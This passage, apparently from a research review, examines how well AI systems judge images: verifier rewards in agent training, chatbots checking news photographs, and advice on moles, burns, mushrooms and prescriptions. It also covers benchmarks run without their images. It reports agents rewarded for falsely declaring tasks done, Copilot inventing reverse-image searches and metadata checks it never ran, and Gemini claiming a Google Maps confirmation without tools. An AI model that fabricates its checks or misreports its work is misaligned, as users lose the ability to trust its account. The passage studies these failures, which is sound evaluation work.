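share of approved runs that failed = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If a verifier is right 90% of the time, about 3% of its rewards go to failed attempts when the agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and 31% do when the agent succeeds on 20%. Agents succeed less often early in training, so the verifier's rewards are least reliable when agents most need them to be reliable.

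An agent can still improve when some of its rewards are false. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with several verifiers, and all of them raised its success rate on OSWorld above the original 22.4%. VAGEN raised it most, to 34.3%, followed by ProRe, to 30.5%. The differences were much smaller in Wang and colleagues' experiment. After training with their verifier, an agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks in at least one of four tries, compared with 45.4% after training with ZeroGUI, a gap of about five tasks.

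During that training, Wang and colleagues' verifier disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of runs, though it rejected only 4.6% of the successful ones. Unless it left many runs without a verdict, most of the disagreements must have been over runs that it approved and the scripts marked as failed. Some of those runs may have succeeded in a way the scripts didn't recognize, but in the others the agent was rewarded for wrongly declaring the task done.

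Developers can do without a visual judge if they can check the state directly. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched for successful runs on live virtual machines, discarded every run that OSWorld's scripts rejected, and trained UI-TARS to imitate each step of the rest. This raised the share of tasks it solved in at least one of eight tries from 22.7% to 30.3%. Reliable checks are especially important for this kind of training, because the agent would learn to copy every step of a wrongly approved run.

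## Can a chatbot tell whether a photograph is real and where it was taken?

An agent with an unclear screenshot can often open a menu or read a file to find out what the computer did. Nobody can go back to the moment a news photograph was taken, so evidence of its origin usually comes from records outside the picture. A camera writes the time, and sometimes the coordinates, into the image file as metadata, but a screenshot of the photograph loses this metadata. News agencies store the photograph with a caption and the photographer's name, and newspapers publish copies with a credit.

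The picture may still contain clues, but they help more with where it was taken than when. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models could tell when and where *New York Times* photographs were taken. Given only the image, the models got the exact date for 0.8–3.2% of the photographs and the location for 16–32.5%. When they were also given three related news articles, none of which contained a test photograph, they got the location about a third of the time and the date less than 5% of the time. Commercial chatbots are much larger and may do better, but a photograph of a street often doesn't show which day it was taken.

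### Matching the picture or describing it

Reverse image search looks for other copies of a picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains that tools such as Google's image search and TinEye make a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, then look for matches in a database. If the search finds the photograph on a newspaper's site, the user can read the caption and credit there.

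Most of the chatbots that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested in 2025 instead described the photograph in words, searched the web for those words and refined the search as they went. But the same description can fit many photographs. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model mistook a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" described photographs of both.

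Reverse image search needs an earlier copy of the photograph to find, and Tonglet and colleagues note that it often returns nothing. It is little help with a photograph taken and posted ten minutes ago, and if the only matching page has a false caption, the search will lead the user to that caption.

### Ten press photographs

The Tow Center gave ten photographs by professional photojournalists to seven models: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked the models whether each photograph was real and what its location, date and source were. An answer counted as fully correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer.

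Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5 did best, but succeeded only just over a quarter of the time. The researchers partly credit its use of what looked like real reverse image search, since it sometimes linked to pages containing the photograph.

The 5% understates how often the chatbots found something useful. They correctly identified locations more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers' names, so many failed answers may still have had the right place. Requiring all three facts was reasonable for these photographs, because all of them had been widely published and a fact-checker could have found the facts fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. Ten photographs are too few to show which kinds of picture are hardest for chatbots.

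With longer research features such as "Deep Research" switched on, the models declined to answer or expressed uncertainty less often, but their answers were not necessarily more accurate.

### Two readings of a flood

One of the ten photographs shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Perplexity identified a car's number plate with part of a blue European Union band, stucco buildings with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. It used these clues to search for the flood and then for photographers who had covered it, and gave the correct place, date and photographer.

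Grok's Deep Research model identified many of the same clues, but also the words "Venice Beach" on somebody's shirt. It considered Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues looked European. This gave the shirt far too much weight. Venice Beach is in California, and people wear shirts with the names of places they don't live in, so the words are hardly more likely in a photograph of Venice than in one of Valencia. The Tow Center found that such errors compound, because a model that has the wrong city then looks for the wrong event and photographer.

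Perplexity weighed the clues better, but this was the only one of the ten photographs it got completely right. Its clues also did not identify Saiz as the photographer, since they would have fitted someone else's picture of the same flood just as well. A user who wanted to credit him would still have needed a published copy with his name on it.

### Genuine photographs called fake

Every model in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Some verdicts changed with the type of file. A model sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

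GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because, it claimed, a thorough reverse search had found no copy in reputable news outlets, and the press would probably have published such a striking scene. This reasoning would be fair if a search capable of finding the photograph had found nothing. But a search for a verbal description can easily miss a published photograph, so finding nothing that way is weak evidence that the photograph is fake. The user can't tell from the answer which kind of search GPT-5 ran, if any.

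### Checks that never happened

Copilot went further and invented an investigation of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have run the image through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, analysed the shadows, searched US copyright records and extracted metadata, which the uploaded screenshot did not contain. It concluded that John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The user cannot easily check such an account, just as with a software agent's false report that a task is done.

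Models also make up checks when their answer is right. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level picture was taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and said that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to tools. Qwen3-VL claimed to have examined Google Earth and placed an Australian road in New Zealand.

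Talreja and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with those of three expert players. An automated judge scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the points in one explanation matched those in another.

| Who explained the location | Country correct | Agreement with an expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert players | 90–97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 22 |
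| Language model told the place but shown no image | Not applicable | 18 |

The experts scored only 57 against one another because different clues can lead to the same country, so a low score alone does not mean an explanation is false. But Qwen scored barely higher than a model that made up its clues without seeing the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he thinks models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support it, some of it fabricated. That would explain why the invented details so often agree with a correct guess. It also means a persuasive list of clues supports the guess less than it appears to.

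### Images made by AI

A user who asks whether a photograph is real may want to know whether a camera took it, whether someone altered it afterwards, or whether it shows the event in the caption. An unaltered photograph of an old fire is real in the first two senses but not the third if its caption describes a recent fire.

*AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes chatbots mistaking AI-generated pictures for real photographs. A picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal drew more than a million views. Google's AI Mode identified it as authentic, but AFP traced it to a web developer who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Copilot also identified a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real, though AFP found that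 it had been made with Gemini. These cases were picked out by fact-checkers, so they don't show how often chatbots make this mistake.

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test of chatbots on videos rather than photographs. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, made 20 videos with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermarks and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 78% of its replies, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Grok in 95%. These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure, which is harsh because a chatbot that cannot tell should decline. But the chatbots rarely admitted that they could not detect AI-made content. ChatGPT did so in only 2.5% of the tests, even though OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

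A hidden watermark gives a chatbot better evidence of whether an image is AI-generated than the image's appearance does. NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini correctly identified all five. Google marks such images with an invisible signal called SynthID, which the Gemini app can check. EBU Spotlight, from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that OpenAI has since adopted SynthID too, and that Gemini can also read Content Credentials, a record of origin attached to a file. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but failing to find one proves little, since another company's generator may have made the image, and people already offer tools that they say remove SynthID.

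Dedicated detectors cannot replace provenance either. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that five detectors mislabelled authentic photographs of the Iran war as AI-generated in 13% of tests overall. Sightengine never made this mistake, but it caught only five of 15 photographs that NewsGuard had substantially altered with AI.

### Full Fact's five months of errors

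In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about the claims it was investigating, just before it published its own findings. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33, 27 concerned images or video. Several models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. ChatGPT mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv, and supplied an Israeli outlet, a date and a street. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

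Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used the API instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that, when it retested the same claims, its website "consistently debunked" them.

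OpenAI's point about links is serious because a model that could not open a link was guessing about a picture it had never received, as in the missing-image problem. Some of the answers look like such guesses. Asked about a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. The test may therefore reveal less about how well models judge pictures than the list of errors suggests, though a model that had not seen the picture should have told the user.

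Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks were probably online for the chatbot to find. Full Fact saw every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture correct itself after the article appeared. Such corrections are useful, but they show that a chatbot can find a published answer, and people often ask about a picture before there is one. Chatbots do better with written claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

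Neither Full Fact nor NewsGuard repeated the Tow Center's test, so their results don't show how often a 2026 chatbot with working image search would find a press photograph's place, date and photographer.

### Where chatbots beat image search

The best evidence that chatbots can tell where a photograph was taken comes from tests on unpublished pictures. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photographs and compared them with Google Lens. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did better than Lens, "but not by much", and the rest did worse. Foeke Postma, who ran the test, told Columbia Journalism Review that the models sometimes pick out signs, plants or building styles that he might not recognise immediately.

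Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round two months later, with 20 of the photographs. Google's AI Mode came first, ahead of o4-mini-high, the earlier winner. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, although it had beaten that model in the Tow Center's test. The two tests depend on different skills, which may explain the reversal. Finding a published copy helped greatly with the Tow Center's press photographs but was impossible with Bellingcat's private holiday pictures, where a model had to work out the location from the scene. Bellingcat scored only the location, so its results don't measure how well models identify dates, photographers or fakes.

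*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they located images from North America and Western Europe more accurately than images from less well-represented regions, and that they relied heavily on landmarks and urban streets.

### From a clue to a verified answer

One of Bellingcat's photographs shows a hotel on a beach, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many models suggested Scheveningen, a Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. That suggestion was useful because it gave an investigator the right country and a specific place to check, but Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, which rules the town out. AI Mode correctly suggested Noordwijk. An investigator could verify that by comparing the hotel and dunes with other pictures of the town, without trusting the model's explanation.

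The same approach works for press photographs if the system really searches for the image. *RW-Post* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that runs a reverse image search through Google's software and collects text from the pages it finds before it reasons about the claim. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), an agent crops one half of a composite news picture, finds a visual match that suggests the person is the journalist Don Lemon, and then reads supporting pages for evidence before it answers. A user can open and read those pages too.

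A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence. In the Tow Center's test, models sometimes expressed certainty in wrong answers and hedged correct ones. For a news photograph, the most useful result a chatbot can return is a link to an early copy with a caption and a credit. If it can't find one, it can still suggest a place to check, provided it states that the date and photographer remain unknown.

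## What happens to advice on health, food and home safety?

A chatbot that misjudges a photograph of a mole, a mushroom or a wall socket can cause the user to be injured, whereas one that gets the location of a news photograph wrong misleads people about an event. Users asking about health, food or home safety usually want to know what to do, so the chatbot has to base a recommendation on what the picture shows, and the user can easily overlook the missing evidence.

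Suppose someone sends a photograph of a mole with an even brown colour and a smooth edge. The model describes it accurately, concludes that it is benign and advises that there's no need to see a doctor. The photograph is enough for the description, but the conclusion also depends on whether the mole has grown in recent months, whether it bleeds and whether close relatives have had melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model had none of this information, and a user who reads only the advice can't tell that it was missing.

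### When "probably harmless" is bad advice

Let p be the probability that the mole is dangerous, C the cost of missing a dangerous one, and c the cost of a doctor's visit that turns out to be unnecessary. People who stay at home lose C only if the mole is dangerous, so their expected cost is pC. People who go have made an unnecessary visit only if the mole is harmless, so their expected cost is (1 − p)c. Going is better when:

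pC > (1 − p)c

p > c / (c + C)

The right-hand side of the second line is the referral threshold. If missing a dangerous mole is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

At p = 2%, the mole is 98% likely to be harmless, so "probably harmless" is true. But staying at home has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200c, or 4c, while going has an expected loss of 0.98c. A model that bases its advice on the most likely diagnosis will give bad advice whenever p is between 0.5% and 50%.

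The 200 is only an illustration, and the formula simplifies a lot. It assumes that the doctor will recognise a dangerous mole in time to treat it. It also assumes that a missed case stays missed, but a person who knows which changes to watch for may still catch it later, which lowers C. A reply that advises against a visit should therefore still say which changes would be a reason to go.

A model can use the same threshold to decide whether to ask a question. Suppose the photograph suggests a 0.3% probability that a mole is dangerous, which is below the threshold, and recent growth is five times as common among dangerous moles as among harmless ones. If the user says the mole has grown, the probability rises to about 1.5% and the advice changes. The question takes a few seconds, so it is worth asking. If no plausible answer could move the probability across the threshold, the question would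 only delay the advice.

A model's confidence in its main diagnosis can't be used in place of p. If a model is 90% confident that a rash is eczema, the other 10% could be cancer or a different harmless rash, and only cancer would be a reason to hurry to a doctor.

### Photographs of skin

Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses for each. Biopsies had identified every lesion, and 171 were malignant. In an analysis they added later, Bhagwat and colleagues counted a list as flagging cancer if it included any cancer.

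ChatGPT's lists included no cancer for 56 of the 171 malignant lesions and included one for 279 of the 485 benign lesions. Gemini missed fewer cancers (32) but listed one for more of the benign lesions (374). These lists are weak evidence either way. ChatGPT listed a cancer for 67% of the malignant lesions and 58% of the benign ones, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2 for a list that includes a cancer and about 0.8 for a list that doesn't.

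If someone has a 1% chance of skin cancer before asking, a list from either model that includes no cancer lowers the chance only to about 0.8%, still above the 0.5% threshold. This person should therefore see a doctor whatever the chatbot replies. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 such people, ten of whom have cancer, and again treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 200 unnecessary visits.

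| Who sees a doctor | Cancers missed | Unnecessary visits | Total cost, in unnecessary visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Those for whom ChatGPT lists a cancer | 3.3 | 569 | about 1,220 |
| Those for whom Gemini lists a cancer | 1.9 | 763 | about 1,140 |
| Everybody | 0 | 990 | 990 |

Following either chatbot is better than never going to a doctor but worse than always going. This result depends on how much worse a missed cancer is assumed to be than an unnecessary visit. If it were only 100 times as bad, following either chatbot would be slightly better than both alternatives.

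The test may also understate how well the chatbots would do in ordinary use. Doctors had judged every lesion worth a biopsy, so many of the benign ones probably looked suspicious, and a typical mole might cause fewer false alarms. Naming a cancer third on a list is also not the same as telling somebody to see a doctor. But the average hides a serious weakness on dark skin. Bhagwat and colleagues gave a list 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first and none if it was absent. On malignant lesions, Gemini averaged about 2.1 points for light and medium skin but 0.65 for dark skin.

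Hospital photographs show more clearly how much a picture can leave out. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, collected 5,811 cases in which hospital staff had asked Yale's dermatologists for an opinion. They compared the models' diagnoses with the dermatologists' and used a separate model to judge which diagnoses were severe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified only 36% of the severe cases as severe from photographs alone, and roughly 55–65% when it also had the referring clinician's notes.

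Some of that gain came from notes that already included a suggested diagnosis. But even with notes that didn't, the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 listed the right diagnosis among its top three rose from 24% to 32%, so the notes supplied evidence the model hadn't got from the photographs. They could also mislead it. The published rates imply that, after reading a note without a suggested diagnosis, GPT-4.1 got wrong about a third of the cases it had got right from the photographs alone.

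These figures don't directly apply to someone photographing a rash at home. The patients were in hospital, 44% of the cases were severe, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Jiang and colleagues also focused on severe cases that the models missed, so the 36% and the 55–65% don't measure how many mild cases a model would have sent for urgent review.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used photographs people had taken of their own skin. In 318 of 716 cases, all three dermatologists reviewing the photographs considered them good enough to judge. Dolphin and Knowles excluded the other 398 cases. That is reasonable for comparing diagnoses, but it removes the photographs for which "I can't tell from this" would most often have been the right reply.

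The comparison used 78 of the remaining cases. In 68% of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash named a condition that at least one of two dermatologists had also named, close to the 74% for a third dermatologist. These figures measure agreement between opinions about a picture, and the dermatologists had no biopsy to check against. The figures don't show how many serious conditions the model missed.

Dolphin and Knowles also asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini to rate their confidence from one to five. All three models gave their top diagnosis an average rating between 4.1 and 4.2, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how sure the dermatologists were (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that referred patients only when the model gave a low confidence rating would therefore fail to refer many cases that the dermatologists found difficult.

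### Burns and other wounds

A model can judge one thing well from a photograph and still misjudge something more important. *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment* (Aykut, Karayıl and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5 chat model on 64 burns from 52 patients at a Turkish emergency department. The model received three smartphone photographs of each burn and a few facts, such as the patient's age and weight. A burn surgeon and two emergency physicians judged the same material, and their consensus served as the correct answer.

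The model estimated the size of burns well. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points of the body's surface, compared with 0.9 for the median estimate of 18 other emergency physicians. But it classified 14 of the 17 deeper burns as superficial, and only two of the 47 superficial burns as deeper. Its classifications matched the panel's for 75% of the burns, while calling every burn superficial would have matched 73%.

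Most of these errors seem to be misreadings, because the 18 physicians saw the same photographs and came much closer to the panel's answers. The panel could also be wrong. Aykut and colleagues note that even experienced clinicians misjudge burn depth, as later comparisons with tissue samples or healing have shown. They recommend adding other methods where possible, such as laser Doppler imaging, which measures blood flow in the skin. Even a chatbot that read the photographs as well as a specialist would have to warn the user that a burn can be deeper than it looks.

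Chatbots gave better advice in *AI vs. MD*, a study of 20 wounds that were slow to heal. From one photograph of each wound, ChatGPT and Gemini identified the typical signs of leg ulcers caused by poor vein function and recommended compression. In a case of dangerously poor blood supply to a limb, both advised an urgent examination of the blood vessels. Neither model differed significantly from the reference standard overall, but the researchers point out that 20 wounds are too few to show that the chatbots were equally good.

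### Medicines on a handwritten prescription

A prescription usually gives a medicine's brand name and not its active ingredient, the substance that has the effect. Two brands can contain the same ingredient, such as paracetamol. If a model gives the wrong ingredient for either brand, the user may take both without realising they overlap, and so take a dangerous dose.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on filling in a form from photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. The form included the active ingredient, which the models had to supply from memory because they could not look it up. Each model read every prescription three times. Two people independently transcribed the prescriptions to provide the correct answers, and a reviewer settled their disagreements.

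| Model | Score on medicines (%) | Wrong ingredients and invented medicines, per reading | Empty fields filled in (%) | Hard-to-read fields left blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1 | 0.88 | 17.1 | 19.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5 | 0.74 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1 | 0.92 | 20.7 | 19.9 |

Every model produced nearly one wrong ingredient or invented medicine per reading, and wrong ingredients were more common. These errors mostly come from gaps in knowledge about Indian brands, and access to a register of medicines might fix many of them. The last two columns show a different problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 left the fewest hard-to-read fields blank, but they also filled in the most fields that were empty on the prescription. They seem to have been more likely to fill in a field whether or not it contained anything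 to read.

Somil and colleagues count a blank in a hard-to-read field as a miss because a person managed to read it. That is reasonable for a transcription test, but leaving a dose blank is usually safer for a patient than stating the wrong one, because the blank gives them a reason to ask the pharmacist.

### Wild mushrooms and plants

The death cap, which causes many of the fatal mushroom poisonings worldwide, has white spores and a cup-shaped sac around the base of its stem. The edible paddy straw mushroom also grows from a sac, but its spores are pinkish. A photograph from above shows neither the sac, which soil often covers, nor the spores. To see the spores' colour, a forager has to leave the cap on paper for some hours and look at the deposit, called a spore print. Smell can help identify other species.

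Eating a wild mushroom is also acceptable only at an extremely low risk, because throwing away an edible one wastes just part of a meal, while eating a death cap can destroy the liver or kill. If poisoning is 100,000 times as bad as losing the meal, the forager should not eat the mushroom if the risk of poisoning is above 0.001%. A model would have to be almost infallible to support eating a mushroom based on a photograph.

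The news article *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a study that gave 12 tools more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One result identified a mushroom as an apple. These figures overstate the danger in one way, since confusing two edible species harms nobody. But the apps show a single name and hide the list of probabilities behind it, so a forager can't see when the second most likely species is deadly.

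The company Quesma tested general chatbots on 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous mushroom species, drawn from a collection with expert-checked labels. Each model had to return a table of five Latin names. Many of the models recognised species very well but also made what Quesma calls "deadly errors", identifying a poisonous species as an edible one. The format left no room for warnings or doubt, so the errors don't show what the same chatbots would tell a user in an ordinary conversation. In a follow-up that included newer models, Quesma concluded that Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at recognising mushrooms but that GPT-6 Astra was "wiser", which probably matters more when choosing a chatbot for this purpose.

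Overall accuracy at identifying plants also doesn't show whether a model's errors could hurt anybody. In *Benchmarking multimodal large language models for medicinal plant identification*, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B identified 90.5% of the plants correctly and GPT-4o 85%, but the harm from the remaining errors depends on which plants the models confused. Wild carrot and poison hemlock look alike, and confusing them once matters more than confusing harmless herbs many times.

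A useful reply to a mushroom photograph would name the likely species and any dangerous lookalikes, and list what to check. It should not say the mushroom is safe to eat, even if the user then reports a reassuring spore print, because beginners make mistakes with spore prints too. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) argues that telling edible from toxic mushrooms takes practical skills that AI systems can't reliably imitate.

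### Wiring and cracked walls

"Probably dead" is also bad advice for the wall socket with an illustrative 10% chance of being live. Checking it with a voltage tester takes a minute or two and a mistake can kill, so the check would be worth doing even if the chance were far below 10%.

A photograph of a cracked wall shows the crack's direction and, if there is a ruler in the picture, its width, but not whether the crack is getting wider or what is happening behind the plaster. A second photograph taken some months later with the same ruler could show whether it has grown. Waiting for that photograph is sensible for a hairline crack that has looked the same for years, but not if the ceiling has begun to sag or doors have suddenly started to stick. A chatbot should ask about such signs before it suggests waiting, and advise an urgent inspection if the user has noticed any.

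### Asking for what is missing

Most of these tests can't show whether a chatbot would ask for more information, because the researchers required a fixed kind of answer. Bhagwat and colleagues asked for three diagnoses without explanations and removed any caveats before scoring. Aykut and colleagues required one of three burn depths. These formats make answers easy to compare, but they keep the chatbot from asking a question first, as a careful person might.

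OpenAI has measured something closer to this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic text conversations about health, each with its own marking criteria. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 "seeks much less context" than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 gave more precise answers when the conversation already contained enough information, and it was better at asking for details before referring someone to a doctor. It did worse mainly at seeking context when information might be missing.

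The total scores barely reflect this change.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 42.0% | 40.1% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Average length of reply (characters) | 2,676 | 3,311 |

One of the three scores went up. Replies became about a quarter longer while the model asked for less information, so a user might get a fuller answer based on fewer facts. That could be an improvement for someone who has already described their symptoms in detail, but GPT-5.4 was weaker in the situation of someone who sends a photograph with the words "Is this serious?" HealthBench doesn't test that case directly. A picture might prompt more questions than text does, or fewer if the model treats it as sufficient evidence.

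### What people supply and what they act on

Users may leave out details that matter if a chatbot doesn't ask for them. For example, a person who doesn't know that growth is a warning sign has no reason to mention that a mole has grown. The referring clinicians in Jiang and colleagues' study knew what a dermatologist would want to read, but even their notes were sometimes incomplete or wrong. In the photograph collection that Dolphin and Knowles used, only about half of the contributors have self-reported demographic details on record. This is at most a hint about how people behave with a chatbot, since they may be more willing to answer questions when they want advice.

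More details don't always help the model either. When Dolphin and Knowles added facts such as the patient's age, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted, Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the dermatologists rose from 57% to 64%, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 68% to 65%. With 78 cases, a drop that small may well be chance. Bhagwat and colleagues found a clearer risk in false details. They gave ChatGPT the wrong skin type for 97 malignant lesions, light instead of dark or the reverse. The correct cancer disappeared from its list of diagnoses for ten lesions and appeared for two. A chatbot should therefore ask about what users can observe, such as bleeding, and be wary of technical labels that users may have guessed.

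Some people have been hospitalised or have died after acting on chatbot advice. UVA Health describes a 60-year-old man who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. It also describes a 19-year-old who got an assurance from ChatGPT that the sedative Xanax would smooth out the effect of kratom, a plant drug, and died after combining the two. Public Citizen reports that people have been hospitalised after eating mushrooms that AI tools had misidentified as edible.

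These cases show that relying on a chatbot's advice can be fatal, but not how often it is, because people who ignore bad advice, or who see a doctor in time because a chatbot urged them to, are rarely written about. The first two cases also didn't involve photographs. To learn whether a confident tone makes people more likely to follow advice, researchers would have to show people the same case with confident and hedged replies and record what they do.

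Even rare harm matters because so many people ask language models for advice. Bhagwat and colleagues cite a figure of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 of them followed advice that injured them, more than 23,000 people would be injured every week.

### Where no expert is close

The referral threshold depends on the time and money a visit takes, which vary widely. Someone who lives near a free clinic may lose an hour. For someone who would lose several days' wages and travel a long way, c might be ten times as high. If C stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 4.8%, and a mole with a 2% chance of being dangerous no longer justifies the trip. Distance can also raise C, because a person who lives far from a hospital may get treatment later when something is wrong. The photograph shows none of this, so a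 chatbot has to ask how easily the user can get to a doctor.

For people without access to an expert, the alternative to a chatbot is often a guess or a search engine. Dolphin and Knowles paid less than half a cent per skin case for Gemini 3 Flash's readings, which agreed with dermatologists almost as often as another dermatologist did. Aykut and colleagues think a model's estimate of a burn's size could help where burn specialists are scarce, provided clinicians still judge the depth. A chatbot that refused to discuss any medical photograph would deprive people who can't reach an expert of useful help.

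Referring everybody also does harm. If the threshold for referral is a 0.5% risk, about 199 of every 200 people just above it will turn out to be fine. Each of them may accept that if the visit is little trouble, but together they fill appointments that sicker people need, and everyone waits longer as the queue grows. People also learn to disregard a chatbot that sends them to a doctor for every freckle, and may then ignore a warning that matters.

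A chatbot can avoid much of this by recommending the easiest step that could settle the question. It might suggest asking a pharmacist about an unreadable dose or retaking a blurred photograph of a rash in better light, and recommend an urgent visit only when signs justify one. After a suspected poisoning, the easiest step is often a phone call to a poison centre. The call takes little effort, so even a small chance that the mushroom was poisonous is reason enough to make it before any symptoms appear.

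## Does a high benchmark score show that a model used the image?

Developers usually cite scores on visual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images with known answers, to support claims about how well a model sees. A high score shows that the model gave many right answers, but not that it got them from the images. Researchers can check this with an ablation test, in which they run the same benchmark without the images. If a model scores 80% with the images and 20% without them on five-option questions, where guessing would give about 20%, it needed the images. If it still scores 70% without them, it could have got most of its right answers from the text.

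### Scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using six benchmarks that cover radiology, microscopy, expert medical cases, college subjects and two kinds of video. They didn't tell the models that the images were missing. They then calculated what they call the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

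A model that gets 45% right without the images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 75%. On average, the four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top.

The ratio makes the text look more informative than it is, because it counts lucky guesses. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the scans, guessing alone would produce a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. On the microscopy benchmark, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the chance rate of about 22% from both figures lowers the ratio to 55%.

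The ratio also depends on how often a model reports that an image is missing. If it answers every question with "no image arrived", it scores zero without images, however easy the questions are to guess. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro got only 32% of MicroVQA right without images, against 68.8% with them. Those results give a mirage score of 47%, and its results on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM give 49%. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added, which would put every mirage score above 50%. These two are lower, perhaps because they come from a separate run.

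Newer models seem to gain more from the images. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *MicroVQA* and tested seven models, including OpenAI's o1, with the images removed. Each model's score fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. In the later study, removing the images lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 18 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 37. The two studies used different instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a mirage score can go out of date quickly.

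### A radiology model that cannot see

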